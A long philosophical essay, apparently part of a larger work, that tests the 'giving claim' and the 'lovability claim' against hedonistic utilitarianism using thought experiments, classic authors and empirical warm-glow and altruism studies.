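Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* suggests that some people who refuse the machine may instead be uneasy about technology or have a status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things already are. It quotes a reversed version of the thought experiment from a 2022 essay by the philosopher Lorenzo Buscicchi. A credible source tells you that you are already in an experience machine, and you have no idea what your real life would be like. You can leave for reality, or stay and have your memory of the conversation wiped. Philosophy Break says that, according to empirical studies, most people would choose to stay.

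In the best-known of these studies, published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard told participants that they had been living in an experience machine by mistake, and asked whether they wanted to disconnect. Those told nothing about their real lives split roughly evenly, as did those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Most of those told that they were really in a maximum-security prison chose to stay in the machine. In 2014, Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine and half in reality. His participants were again fairly evenly divided, although a large majority of them had rejected the machine in a version like Nozick's.

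So status quo bias probably accounts for a good deal of the original reaction. Nozick advised readers who felt like plugging in to notice whether their first impulse had been to refuse, but we would expect the bias to affect first impulses especially. The results don't show that hedonism is true either. If people cared only about their experiences, hardly anyone should leave a satisfactory life in the machine for a reality they know nothing about, yet about half of De Brigard's participants said they would. Some of them may have been curious, or have expected reality to be more pleasant.

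These studies all concern the experience machine, so they bear only indirectly on the giving claim. Someone might see nothing wrong with pleasant illusions and still want to be the one who cooks for her father. But a similar bias could affect that wish. If Ana has cooked for Ben every year, she may simply dislike change. We can check by supposing instead that the caterer has cooked Ben's birthday dinner very well for the past twenty years, and this year Ana has the afternoon free. If she would like to take over, her wish isn't an attachment to the status quo.

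### Is it vanity?

Even if Ana genuinely wants to be the one who gives, this may not reflect well on her, because she may care more about being a good daughter than about Ben.

Williams (1981), in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, examines this sort of charge, mainly as it is made against people who refuse to do something detestable even though refusing will lead to a worse result. Their critics accuse them of keeping their own hands clean at other people's expense. Williams thinks the charge is fair only if the person has a particular kind of motive. He distinguishes acting out of great love for Isolde from acting out of concern for one's image of oneself as a great Tristan. A self-indulgent person, in this sense, has replaced a thought about what the situation requires with a thought about his own disposition, and takes pleasure in expressing it.

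Utilitarians can be guilty of this too. Williams imagines a man who, for the sake of the general welfare, abandons someone who depends on him. We might suspect that he cares less about other people than about "himself caring about other people".

Ana's wish need not fall under the charge, because wanting to cook for Ben is different from wanting to be the sort of person who cooks for her father. Williams similarly says that generous people don't typically reason from the premise that they are generous. In a footnote, he suggests that an account of how generosity does show up in their thinking should start from "I want to help". Ungenerous people can also notice that "he needs help", and there is nothing specially generous about thinking "I ought to help".

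That is the form of the wish in the giving claim, but it doesn't settle how generous people feel when somebody else helps first. If a neighbour's car is stuck in the snow and three people are already pushing it out, a generous passer-by will usually be pleased. His "I want to help" meant that he wanted the neighbour to have help and was willing to provide it. Williams doesn't apply the substitution test, and without it his footnote gives the giving claim only modest support.

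He also discusses the thought "not through me", which people have when they refuse to be the one who does something terrible. He argues that these words do not in themselves express any motive. One person may fear contamination, another may be too proud to give in to threats, and a third may simply have strong reasons against the act. The same is presumably true of "let it be me". Ana might say it out of love, or out of rivalry with her sister, whose cooking last year everyone still talks about.

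If Ana cares mostly about her own image, her smaller choices may show it. She will want to make the dish that attracts compliments and will be slow to volunteer for the washing-up. Adams, in his paper on self-love, describes a subtler failing in someone who always insists on the most burdensome role, even when others are willing to take it and everyone would be better off if one of them did. Adams hesitates to call him selfish, because he isn't after any obvious good for himself. So the wish to give can go wrong without being vain or selfish, if someone puts too much weight on it.

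### Mrs Fidget

Lewis invented the classic example of such a person. Mrs Fidget "lived for her family". She did all the washing, badly, although they could afford a laundry and begged her to use one. She cooked hot meals in midsummer for people who had told her, almost in tears, that they liked cold ones. If they stayed out until two or three in the morning, she sat up for them, so they stopped going out much. When she died, the whole family brightened up. Lewis thinks she must have known what she was doing to them, and that she carried on because otherwise she would have had to admit she wasn't necessary.

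Mrs Fidget doesn't quite refute the giving claim, since she didn't please anybody. Lewis's Dr Quartz is harder to dismiss because he was a devoted teacher who did his pupils a great deal of good. But he couldn't bear the independence he had spent his life teaching them. They visited him in the evenings to talk until, sooner or later, each disagreed with him, and after that he always claimed to be busy.

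Lewis thinks both of them needed to be needed. The proper aim of giving is to make the gift unnecessary, as when parents feed children so that they will one day feed themselves. But the instinct to give makes us want others to have only the good that we can provide ourselves. It therefore needs help from a much higher love, a desire for the other person's good "from whatever source that good comes".

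On this view, the best kind of love would not mind at all if the caterer cooked the dinner, and wanting to be the giver would be a weakness. But Ana can want Ben to have a good dinner whoever cooks it and also want to cook it herself. Lewis himself says that the higher love should help or tame the instinct, which is not the same as getting rid of it. He also describes a fencing master's delight at being disarmed by his own pupil, and the master would probably be less pleased if somebody else had taught the young man to fence.

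The critic can also distinguish Ana's wish to be the one who cooks Ben's birthday dinner, if he is going to have one, from a wish that Ben should need her to cook for him. Only the second wish gives her a reason to keep him helpless. Similarly, someone who cares about keeping her promises has a reason to keep the ones she has made, but no reason to make promises just to have more to keep.

This answer raises a problem. If Ana's pleasing Ben is good in itself, as the argument from benevolence concludes, why wouldn't more of it be better? The critic could say that giving is good only when an occasion for it arises, so nothing is missing if there is no occasion. But then a world in which nobody could do anything for anyone would be no worse for that. The critic could instead accept that there is some reason to create occasions for giving, but say that the harm of making people needy outweighs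 it. This seems the better option, because people do create harmless occasions for giving, such as birthdays.

### The better helper

Ben may also have an interest in who helps him. Suppose he falls into a river. Ana would have a 70 per cent chance of saving him, and a lifeguard standing next to her would have a 95 per cent chance. Only one of them can go, because they would get in each other's way. Ana should let the lifeguard go, and it would be appalling if she went instead because she wanted to be the one to save him.

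The giving claim doesn't imply otherwise. Let $v$ be the value of Ben's survival, and let $g$ be the additional value, if any, of Ana's being the one who saves him. It would be better for Ana to go only if

$$0.7\,(v + g) > 0.95\,v,$$

which means that $g$ would have to be more than about 36 per cent of $v$. Nobody who thinks that giving is good in itself has to think it is worth more than a third of a father's life. Ana's own wishes point the same way, since a daughter who loved Ben would want him to have the better rescuer.

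The case is harder for the critic if Ana and the lifeguard are equally good. Any positive value of $g$ should then make it better that Ana goes. Yet it hardly seems to matter who goes, and it would be odd for Ana to regret afterwards that it hadn't been her. Perhaps giving has value here, but too little to notice beside the value of a life. Or perhaps only some kinds of giving have this value. When Ben is recovering at home and needs someone to sit with him, Ana may mind a great deal if a hired companion does it instead.

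The critic can accept either explanation, but both limit how much the giving claim can justify. A utilitarian can fairly object to someone who chooses a less effective way of helping strangers because it feels more personal. With strangers, there may be no relationship for $g$ to reflect, and the difference in results may be large.

### A separate ranking for each person

Some consequentialists would accommodate Ana's wish by letting outcomes have different values for different people. Sen argued in the early 1980s that the value of a state of affairs can depend on the position of the person evaluating it. Douglas Portmore's *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011) develops a theory of this kind, which ranks outcomes for each agent by how much reason that agent has to want them. Each person should still bring about the best available outcome according to their own ranking.

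Recall the two strangers with the broken-down car, who can cook for their parents only if Ana gives up cooking for Ben to drive them. Suppose that total welfare, $W$, is the same either way. Let $g_A$ be 1 if Ana cooks for her father and 0 if she doesn't, define $g_1$ and $g_2$ in the same way for the strangers, and let $k$ be the weight of giving. Ana's ranking is then

$$V_A = W + k\,g_A.$$

She scores $W + k$ if she drives on and only $W$ if she stops, so she should drive on. She can still give way to a lifeguard, because a large enough difference in $W$ outweighs $k$. Fénelon's refusal to hate God so that others might love God has the same structure, although he would not have let anything outweigh it.

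The strangers' rankings are $W + k\,g_1$ and $W + k\,g_2$, and both put Ana's stopping first. Neither they nor Ana have made a mistake. They disagree about which outcome is better, and the theory has no further ranking that could settle it. One might try adding the three together, but this gives

$$V_A + V_1 + V_2 = 3W + k\,(g_A + g_1 + g_2),$$

which simply counts how many children cook for their parents. That brings back the agent-neutral verdict that Ana should stop and help, so a theory can't both preserve her special reason and tell everyone to maximise the same total.

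An uninvolved passer-by whose own father lives abroad ranks both outcomes equally, because $W$ is the same and his own giving is unaffected. Likewise, if caterers took over from every child in the country except him, and everyone was just as happy, he would rank the result no lower. Anyone who thinks such a country would be missing something, no matter who judges it, has to count giving as good from everyone's point of view, and then has to tell Ana to stop for the strangers.

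## Experiments on wanting to help and wanting others to be helped

Economists also add a term for a person's own giving to what she maximises, but they do it to predict her choices and take no view on which outcome is better. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, models a donor's utility as

$$U(x, G, g),$$

where $x$ is what she spends on herself, $G$ is what the charity receives from all its donors together, and $g$ is her own gift. Utility here only records what she would choose, so a higher number need not mean a more pleasant feeling. Her gift counts twice, once as part of $G$ and once by itself. The benefit she gets from $g$ by itself is the warm glow.

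Suppose Ana has 60 dollars and may give some of it to a food bank that has no other donors. The table shows three utility functions she might have. She gives 30 dollars under each one, because the food bank's total and her own gift are equal when nobody else gives. So her choice can't show which of the two she cares about. Now suppose the government takes 18 of her 60 dollars in tax and passes the money to the food bank.

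| What Ana cares about | Her utility | Gift before the tax | Gift after the tax | Food bank's total after the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own spending and the food bank's total | $\frac{1}{2}\ln x + \frac{1}{2}\ln G$ | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| Her own spending, the total and her own gift | $\frac{1}{2}\ln x + \frac{1}{4}\ln G + \frac{1}{4}\ln g$ | 30 | 18 | 36 |
| Her own spending and her own gift | $\frac{1}{2}\ln x + \frac{1}{2}\ln g$ | 30 | 21 | 39 |

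If Ana cares only about the food bank's total, she cuts her gift by the full 18 dollars, to 12. She still has 30 dollars for herself and the food bank still gets 30, as she chose before, and she doesn't mind that part of the food bank's money now comes from the government. Economists call this complete crowding out. If she also cares about her own gift, she cuts it by only 12 dollars, and the food bank ends up with more.

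Crowding out is complete here only because the money came from Ana. Suppose a stranger gave the 18 dollars instead. If Ana cared only about the total, she would cut her gift by 9, because the windfall would let her spend more on herself while the total still rose. If she cared only about her own gift, she would still give 30.

Showing that people care about their own gifts is not enough to establish the giving claim, because an experiment can show that people care who gives without showing why. Andreoni lists social pressure and guilt among the motives besides altruism, and *Altruism and Egoism/Warm Glow in Economics and Psychology* distinguishes six kinds of egoism or warm glow. Someone who feels guilty unless she gives away a tenth of her income cares about $g$, but she may not particularly want to please anybody.

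### Gifts that add nothing

In *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, Crumpler and Grossman (2008) in effect ran the substitution test with money. Students at Saint Cloud State University in Minnesota each picked a charity from a list of ten, and the experimenter promised it 10 dollars. Each student then received 10 dollars and could pass on any part of it, but the experimenter's contribution shrank by the same amount. A student who passed on 2 dollars went home with 8, and the charity still got 10. (In the last of the six sessions, both amounts were 15 dollars.) Anyone who cared only about what the charity received would have kept everything.

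Of the 144 students who made a decision, 102 could say afterwards how much their charity would have received if they had given part of their money. Of these, 57 per cent gave something, and the average gift was about a fifth of what the student had. In similar experiments where gifts did increase the charity's total, average gifts ranged from 30 to about 50 per cent. Crumpler and Grossman infer that warm glow motivates a substantial part of giving, at least in a laboratory. But the comparison is between different groups, who had different charities to choose from, so it gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

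Confusion could explain some of the giving, because a student who misunderstood the rules could err only by giving too much. For the last four sessions, the experimenters added a two-question quiz to the decision form, which made students work out that a gift wouldn't change the charity's total. Among students who understood the rules, 77 per cent gave something in the first two sessions and 51 per cent did in the last four. Students in the first two sessions could also have their names listed as donors, which may account for some of the difference. Even with the quiz, about half of the students gave money just after working out that it wouldn't benefit the charity.

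But the students may have been helping the experimenter, since every dollar they gave saved him a dollar. Crumpler and Grossman admit that some students may have given out of kindness to him, or because they thought he wanted them to. *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* (2011) therefore adds a treatment to this design in which the experimenters are the recipients, to measure how generous people feel towards them.

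A student who gives 2 dollars under these rules is in much the same position as Ana when she cooks even though the caterer is free. But Ben eats Ana's food, whereas nobody at the charity can tell which of the 10 dollars came from the student. The student may want to do her part more than she wants to please anyone.

### Taxes and voluntary gifts

If people want to be the ones who give, it is unclear whether a tax can satisfy that wish, because the money is theirs but they didn't decide to give it. Crumpler and Grossman describe an earlier experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston in which students started with either 18 dollars for themselves and 2 for a charity, or 15 and 5, and could then give more. When the experimenters just announced these amounts, students with 15 dollars did not give less, even though the charity already had more. When the experimenters said that everyone had started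 with 20 dollars and paid 2 or 5 of it to the charity as a tax, the students who had paid 5 gave less by the full 3-dollar difference.

The payoffs were the same under both descriptions, so students who cared only about the charity's total should have behaved the same way. Eckel and her colleagues think those who knew about the tax counted it as their own giving. Resentment could also explain some of the result, since people who have just heard they paid a tax may feel less like giving.

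Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007), in *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, compared the two motives directly. They gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains while proposing transfers to a local food bank. Half the transfers were compulsory, and the women could accept or reject the others. After the session, the experimenters carried out one transfer of each kind, chosen at random.

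Compulsory payments to the food bank raised activity in the ventral striatum, a region that also responds when people receive money for themselves. The ten women who responded more strongly to the food bank's gains than to their own accepted 58 per cent of the voluntary transfers that cost them money, and the other nine accepted 31 per cent. So it seems people can find it rewarding when others get help, even help they didn't choose to give. But when a transfer was voluntary, the women reported about 10 per cent more satisfaction and showed more activity in several reward-related regions.

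This second finding could arise simply because a woman who can refuse a transfer can avoid the ones she dislikes. The women refused 55 per cent of the costly transfers, which left them richer on average. Harbaugh and his colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each refused transfer counted as a payoff of zero. The difference in satisfaction shrank but remained, as did the difference in activity in most of these regions. The researchers take this as support for warm glow.

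The result is tentative because the study had only 19 participants, all of them women. It also compares having a choice with having none, and the voluntary condition includes the times a woman chose to keep her money. The women may simply have liked deciding for themselves, which they would presumably also like in matters that affect only them, such as what to eat for lunch.

### How strong the wish is

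We can't tell from a single measure of crowding out how much weight people put on their own giving. Even if Ana cared nothing for the food bank's total, she would cut her gift by 9 dollars after the tax, because she would be poorer. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, point out that crowding out of 80 per cent could come from people who care mostly about the total, or from people who care only about their own gift. They suggest measuring crowding out twice, once when others have given little and once when others have given a lot. As the recipient gets more, a further dollar does less good, so the wish to give should make up more of a donor's remaining motive.

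The experimenters paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had just burned. A foundation would spend a fixed sum on books for the child, and the student could add to it. No one else was giving the child books. Each student made six decisions with different sums, knowing that one decision would be carried out.

When the foundation's gift rose from 4 to 10 dollars and students had 6 dollars less to divide, they cut their own gifts by 97 per cent of the increase, close to what people who cared only about the child's books would do. When the foundation's gift rose from 28 to 34 dollars, they cut their gifts by 82 per cent of the increase. The drop from 97 to 82 per cent would be expected if students also cared about their own giving, but it isn't conclusive, because chance would produce a drop of that size about 7 per cent of the time.

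Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues then estimated the weights in a utility function like the ones in Ana's table. For the group as a whole, the weight was 0.594 on the child's total and 0.021 on the student's own gift, so warm glow made up about 3 per cent of their generosity. On the best estimates, 37 students cared only about the child's total, 33 cared about both the total and their own gift, and eight cared only about their own gift. Each student's two weights were estimated from only six decisions, so some students are probably in the wrong group.

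The weights can be checked against the Minnesota experiment, where a student's gift didn't change $G$. A student with the average Pittsburgh weights would give away a share of her money equal to

$$\frac{0.021}{1 - 0.594} \approx 0.05,$$

or about 50 cents out of 10 dollars. The Minnesota students gave about 2 dollars. Kindness to the experimenter may explain some of the gap, and so may differences between the students or a formula that doesn't fit people very well. The experiments agree better on when a wish to give has an effect. Where giving less meant fewer books for the child, it hardly showed, but it was easy to see where the charity was certain to get its money anyway.

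The size of a gift may matter less to the donor than having given at all. Carpenter (2018), in *The Shape of Warm Glow*, reports on a fundraiser designed to measure this. For donors who named warm glow as their main motive, the benefit rose with the size of the gift, but each extra dollar added less than the one before. Such a donor could be content to leave most of the giving to others, as long as she had given something.

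### When someone else helps

If the giving claim is right, people will be somewhat disappointed when somebody else helps first. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested a similar prediction in the first of five studies published in 1988. Participants expected to do a task that could spare another student some of the electric shocks she was due to receive. Some were then told that they wouldn't be doing the task and that she would get no shocks anyway. Participants who had felt a lot of empathy for her were in just as good a mood when she escaped the shocks by other means as when they had helped her themselves.

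This result is a problem for the giving claim if it is meant to cover benevolent people in general, since people who feel strong empathy for someone in trouble are about as benevolent as laboratory subjects get. Adams would have predicted the result for people who are merely benevolent. It is also what one would hope for in an emergency, since it would be hard to admire someone who was sorry to hear that the shocks were off.

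Young children seem to react in the same way. In a 2012 study, Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Michael Tomasello measured the pupils of two-year-olds who watched an adult in need of help. Pupils widen with arousal. The children's arousal fell about as much when another adult helped as when the children did, and it stayed high when nobody helped.

In a later study from the same group, two- and three-year-olds accidentally caused the harm. Their arousal subsided if they could repair it themselves, but not if somebody else did. When the children had not caused the harm, anyone's help was enough. So even very young children may sometimes need to be the ones who help. But pupil size doesn't reveal exactly what a child wants, and these children may have wanted to make amends, which is different from generosity. If Ana breaks Ben's favourite bowl and her sister replaces it before she can, Ana may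 still feel that she owes him something.

All these studies involve need or harm, where ending the trouble matters much more than who ends it. Ben's birthday is different because he isn't in any trouble and will get a good dinner whoever cooks it.

### Spending money on other people

The best-known experiments on the pleasures of giving provide less evidence about this than one might expect. In 2008 Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton gave 46 people either 5 or 20 dollars in the morning to spend by the end of the afternoon. They told some to spend it on themselves and the rest to spend it on somebody else or a charity. Those who spent the money on others were happier that evening, and the amount made no difference.

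A sample of 46 is small, so Aknin and her colleagues, including both of her original co-authors, published a much larger replication in 2020, with the design and analysis registered in advance. In the first experiment, 712 students bought something for themselves or for a stranger in need, and those who bought for a stranger were happier straight afterwards. In the second, 1,950 adults recalled spending money on themselves or on someone else, and the researchers found no difference in happiness between the two groups. In the third, 5,199 people did a more engaging version of the memory task, and there was a small difference. The effect is probably real, but it is much easier to detect just after a purchase than when people recall one.

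These experiments don't show that people want to be the giver. Someone who buys a toy for a sick child may be happy because the child will have a toy. The experiments compare people who spend money on others with people who spend it on themselves. To show that people want to be the giver, they would have to compare people who buy the toy with people who see the same toy reach the same child when someone else pays for it.

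Work on impact is more informative. In a 2013 study, Aknin and others asked people to donate either to UNICEF or to a campaign that bought bed nets against malaria and made clear what the money would do. Larger gifts went with greater happiness among donors to the bed-net campaign, but not among donors to UNICEF. This is hard to explain if the pleasure comes from handing over money, since both groups did that. It suggests that donors enjoy having helped someone, which is closer to what Ana wants. But seeing what a gift does is different from being the only person who could have given it. Ana can watch Ben enjoy his dinner and know that she pleased him, even if the caterer would have pleased him just as much.

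### Whether the glow was the aim

If an experiment found that people reliably feel better when they give than when somebody else does, a sceptic might conclude that they give in order to feel better. The terms economists use encourage this conclusion. Crumpler and Grossman, following Andreoni, use "pure egoist" for a person who cares about her own gift but not about the total the charity receives, and they say that she buys a private good with her donation.

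Butler's reply to the egoists applies here too, and Brunero (2002) adds a useful distinction in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*. Alice wants her father to be healthy as a means to something else, because she believes that his health will make her mother happy. Barry also wants his father to be healthy, and this desire gives him a warm feeling, but he need not have any belief about the feeling, so it can't be what guides him. Brunero is replying to the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who compare people hooked on the pleasure of helping to a heroin addict who can get the drug only by helping others. The addict is like Alice, since he helps because he believes that it will get him heroin.

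Most people who feel good after giving may well be like Barry, and a brain scan that detects the feeling can't show that they gave in order to get it. But people learn what makes them feel good. Someone who has read about Dunn's experiment and buys a colleague a coffee to cheer herself up is like Alice on that occasion. Whether a person gives for the sake of the feeling can therefore vary from one gift to the next.

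Asking people why they help won't reliably reveal their ultimate goals, because they often don't know them or won't admit to them. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article in a psychology magazine, suggests changing the situation so that helping is no longer the best way to reach the suspected goal. If people still help, that goal wasn't the ultimate one. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) used this method to test whether empathic people help for the pleasure of seeing someone improve. Participants could help a young woman in need, and only some of them expected to hear how she got on. If those with strong empathy had been helping for that pleasure, they should have helped more when they expected to hear about her progress, but they didn't.

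This was an ignorance test, and it leaves open whether they wanted to be the ones who helped, because nobody else was offering to. The Minnesota experiment included a substitute for the students' help but didn't test ignorance, since every student knew what they had given and could enjoy the thought. Ana's choice before her year in Antarctica combined both tests, and also offered her a film that she would enjoy as much as cooking. That last part is hard to reproduce because people know that they tried to help, even if an experimenter keeps them from learning whether it worked.

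Adams had already argued that a desire can include oneself without being selfish. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, gives a test for whether such a desire is selfish. He imagines Nate, who sees a car flip over and runs to pull out Brenda, the woman trapped under it. Others are nearby, but Nate ultimately wants to help her himself. May calls this desire altruistic because satisfying it requires a benefit to Brenda but not to Nate. Milhouse, who wants to steal a kiss from Lisa and doesn't care how she feels about it, also has a desire about himself and someone else, but his is egoistic. By May's test, Ana's wish is altruistic, since she can't please Ben unless he is pleased. Ana, Milhouse and the guilty donor have different motives, though economists may find it convenient to represent them all with the single letter $g$.

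### Who wants to be the giver

The giving claim is not true of every benevolent person. More than two fifths of the Pittsburgh students seem to have cared only about how many books the child got, and Batson's most empathic participants were content for someone else to solve the problem. But many people do care about giving something themselves, particularly once the recipient is sure to be all right, and that is enough for the argument from benevolence.

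The argument's second step counts only what people still want on reflection. The Minnesota quiz prompted a little reflection, and 51 per cent of students gave in the sessions that used it, compared with 77 per cent in the sessions that didn't. If the quiz caused the drop, some students in the sessions without it gave partly because they hadn't noticed that giving made no difference. The 51 per cent figure is better evidence for the giving claim because those students gave even after the quiz.

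Few of the people in these experiments were fond of the person they helped. Some of Dunn's participants may have bought a present for a friend, but the charities, the burned-out families and the student facing shocks were all strangers, so these experiments hardly test the giving claim between people like Ana and Ben. Studies of the support that couples give each other come closer. A better test would offer adult children the choice between making a birthday present for a parent and having an equally good one delivered. The test would require the parents to like both presents equally, which few parents would.

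## Wanting others to be worthy of love

In the experiments on giving, recipients got money, books or an escape from electric shocks, and it hardly mattered what sort of people they were. According to the lovability claim, benevolent people do care what sort of people others are, because they want them to be worthy of love.

Wanting others to be worthy of love can involve two different wishes. Carla may want her fifteen-year-old son, Leo, to have qualities that merit love for his sake, because she thinks he will be better off with them. Or she may want this for her own sake, because she wants somebody in her life whom she can love, and Leo is the obvious candidate. She could easily have both wishes.

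### The contentment drug

A doctor offers Carla a drug for Leo. If he takes it, he will be content for the rest of his life, but also idle and unkind. Without it, he will become a kind and fairly industrious man with the usual worries, and will enjoy life less. The family can afford to support him, and his unkindness will harm no one, because he will gloat over other people's misfortunes only in private and will be too lazy to cause any. Carla will be sorry, but he will gain more pleasure than she loses. A hedonistic utilitarian has to recommend the drug, but many parents would refuse it.

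The unkindness matters more here than the idleness, since many idle people are very lovable. If a drug would make her son idle but not unkind, a mother might refuse it because he would waste his talent for the cello.

Carla's refusal doesn't show which wish she has, but we can vary the case to find out. Suppose she has a month to live. If she still refuses, she isn't refusing in order to have someone to love. Or suppose she will live to be ninety and also has two delightful daughters. If she now accepts the drug for Leo, she mainly wanted someone to love. Most parents who refused the original offer would probably refuse in both cases too, and would be offended by the suggestion that a daughter could replace their son.

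This seems to favour the critic of utilitarianism, but a utilitarian with an objective list theory can refuse the drug too. If Carla refuses for Leo's sake, she presumably thinks that being kind is good for him, and the utilitarian can put kindness on the list and conclude that the drug would make him worse off. Carla's refusal counts against welfarism only if she thinks Leo's kindness is good, and not just good for Leo. How she would feel about the man he would become might show which she thinks. If she would pity him, she thinks he is missing something, but if she would be ashamed of him while admitting that he had nothing to complain of, her objection isn't about his welfare.

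### Being loved and being lovely

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), holds that people naturally want "not only to be loved, but to be lovely", meaning to be a proper object of love. He argues that only vain people enjoy being praised for something they never did, since the praise is really for someone else. People who have behaved well and got no credit often take comfort in having deserved it. The wish to deserve approval therefore can't just be a wish for approval.

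If Smith is right, getting people to love Leo need not be Carla's only reason for wanting him to be kind. But Smith is writing about what people want for themselves, so applying his claim to what Carla wants for her son requires a further premise.

In *Love as a Moral Emotion*, David Velleman (1999) quotes Rawls's remark that love includes a desire to advance another's good as that person's "rational self-love would require". If Smith is right that nothing matters more to a wise man than deserving approval, Leo's rational self-love would require him to be worthy of love, and Carla, who loves him, will want this for him. The argument works, but it makes being worthy of love part of Leo's own good, so an objective list utilitarian can count it as part of his welfare.

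Smith's account of why we want to be worthy of love suggests another explanation of why we want others to be worthy of it too. He thinks we admire other people's characters first and then want to be like them. If so, Carla approves of kindness in others before she wants it for herself, so she doesn't need to extend that approval from herself to them. But admiring something is different from wanting it to exist, since people can admire comets without wishing there were more of them.

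### Wishing people well and delighting in them

In his *Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), the philosopher Francis Hutcheson divided love into love of benevolence, which is wishing someone well, and love of complacence, or esteem, which is delight in someone's good qualities. Hutcheson points out that nobody can bribe us into esteeming a man we think cruel and treacherous, although a bribe may get us to pretend. We also can't help esteeming a generous person we hear of in some distant part of the world. Benevolence is much less selective. Hutcheson thinks it requires us only to suppose that the other person is capable of virtue. A parent may wish a dissolute ("abandon'd") child very well while hating the way he behaves.

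Benevolence is a desire for another person's good, and complacence is pleasure in their excellence, so neither kind of love is a desire that they be lovable. John Clarke, a schoolmaster in Hull, complained in 1726 that Hutcheson had conflated the two. As Tilley (2019) recounts in *Francis Hutcheson and John Clarke on Desire and Self-Interest*, Clarke granted that our delight in generous people is as disinterested as our pleasure in the smell of a rose. But he thought we could infer nothing from this about what people ultimately want, which in his view was always their own pleasure.

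With an extra premise, each kind of love can give rise to one of Carla's wishes. If she wishes Leo well and thinks that being kind is part of a person's well-being, she will want him to be kind, for his sake. If she delights in kind people and wants that delight, she will want there to be kind people, for her own sake. A hedonist will reject the premise about well-being, but he can accept the wish for delight because he can count the delight as welfare.

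Hutcheson also gives an example in which neither self-interest nor affection seems to be at work. Everyone is glad when pirates are destroyed. But suppose a band of them is stranded forever on a desert island, where they can't harm anyone else. Would we want them to kill one another, or to become kind and found an honest, happy society with laws and families? Hutcheson expects everyone to choose the happy society.

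He is probably right, but the kind pirates are also much happier than the dead ones, so the choice doesn't show that we care about their kindness. We can imagine another island where the pirates live long, happy lives and are as unkind as ever. If we would still prefer them to become kind, without being any happier, then we want them to be lovable. We don't want this in order to have someone to love, because we will never meet them. Some people might object only because pirates don't deserve to be happy. To avoid that objection, we can make the islanders the pirates' grandchildren, who have never robbed anybody. Many people would then have a weaker preference than Carla has about her son, and some might have none.

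### Edwards's circle

The American theologian Jonathan Edwards uses the same division in *Showing wherein the essence of true virtue consists*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of True Virtue* (1765). He argues that virtue can't fundamentally consist in delight in other people's virtue. If virtue were the love of virtue, then the virtue being loved would itself be the love of virtue, and so on for ever. Edwards objects that such a virtue "is without beginning, and hangs on nothing".

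Edwards concludes that virtue begins with benevolence towards all beings that can perceive and will, whatever their merits. Love of virtuous people comes afterwards. Someone who cares about everybody will naturally love others who do the same, and will wish them even more good because of it.

Like the regress of giving, the argument doesn't rule out that being lovable is good in itself. But it makes the critic rely on welfare, because the drug would most obviously take away Leo's concern for other people's welfare. Utilitarians will welcome this, though they still have to explain why such concern would be good only for its effects, since the drug affects only Leo's and Carla's welfare and increases the total.

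Edwards also thinks that lovability adds up across people. The value of someone's benevolence depends on both how benevolent and how great a being they are, so the same benevolence is worth more in two people than in one. One could therefore try to maximise lovability, much as utilitarians try to maximise welfare.

### Whether love answers to merit

All this assumes that some people merit love more than others do, which is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* distinguishes *eros*, which responds to the merits of its object, from *agape*, which creates value in its object, as Christians have traditionally thought God's love does. On the philosopher Gabriele Taylor's account of merit-based love, if Carla loves Leo, she wants to benefit him and be with him, and she has at least some of these wants because she believes he has characteristics that make it worthwhile. If his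 kindness is one of those characteristics, the drug would remove a reason for loving him, so the lovability claim is not weakened.

Harry Frankfurt holds in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) that what we love acquires value for us because we love it (quoted in Alan Soble's 2005 review, *Love and Value, Yet Again*). He says that his children are valuable to him in the first place because he loves them, not the other way round.

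If Frankfurt is right, Leo doesn't have to merit Carla's love before she gives it, so the drug can't deprive him of that merit. Her wish that he have the qualities that make someone worthy of love then has no object, since there are no such qualities. Carla can still want him to be kind, because she thinks kindness is good or good for him, but that is a wish for him to be good, not for him to be worthy of love. She can also still want someone to love. She may be unable to love an unkind man, and Frankfurt thinks that loving is itself important to people. But a second drug, which made Carla love Leo whatever he was like, would protect her from losing someone to love just as well as keeping Leo off the first one.

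Velleman agrees that people don't earn love by their good qualities, but he thinks love responds to a value that every person has. This value is what Kant called a rational nature, which Velleman understands as a capacity to care about things reflectively. When we love someone, we become so aware of this value in them that we drop our emotional defences against them. We love only some people, partly because we can see this value in only some of them.

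On this view, Leo is exactly as worthy of love with the drug as without it, as long as he can still care about things and reflect on them. This blocks the third step of the argument from benevolence, which requires two outcomes with the same total pleasure to differ in how many people are worthy of love. If both outcomes contain the same people, and all of them keep this capacity, the number worthy of love is the same in each. Carla might still want Leo's value to show. Velleman allows that whether we find someone lovable depends on how well their looks and behaviour express their value as a person, and gloating presumably expresses it badly. But Carla could deal with that by looking at Leo more carefully, without changing him.

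Several familiar facts suggest that love doesn't depend on merit. Parents love newborn babies, who have had no chance to be kind to anyone. Velleman mentions relatives whom people love dearly but can't stand to be with. According to an old argument, if John loved Mary for her qualities, he should be willing to exchange her for Jill, who has the same qualities in a slightly higher degree, and he isn't. Soble replies that Mary may be irreplaceable because nobody else combines those qualities in quite the same way. He also asks why, if Frankfurt is right, we love one person and not another, and is disappointed that Frankfurt's only answer is natural causes that nobody understands very well. He suggests testing the theory on hatred, since we would think someone needed help if he hated a neighbour for no reason to do with the neighbour.

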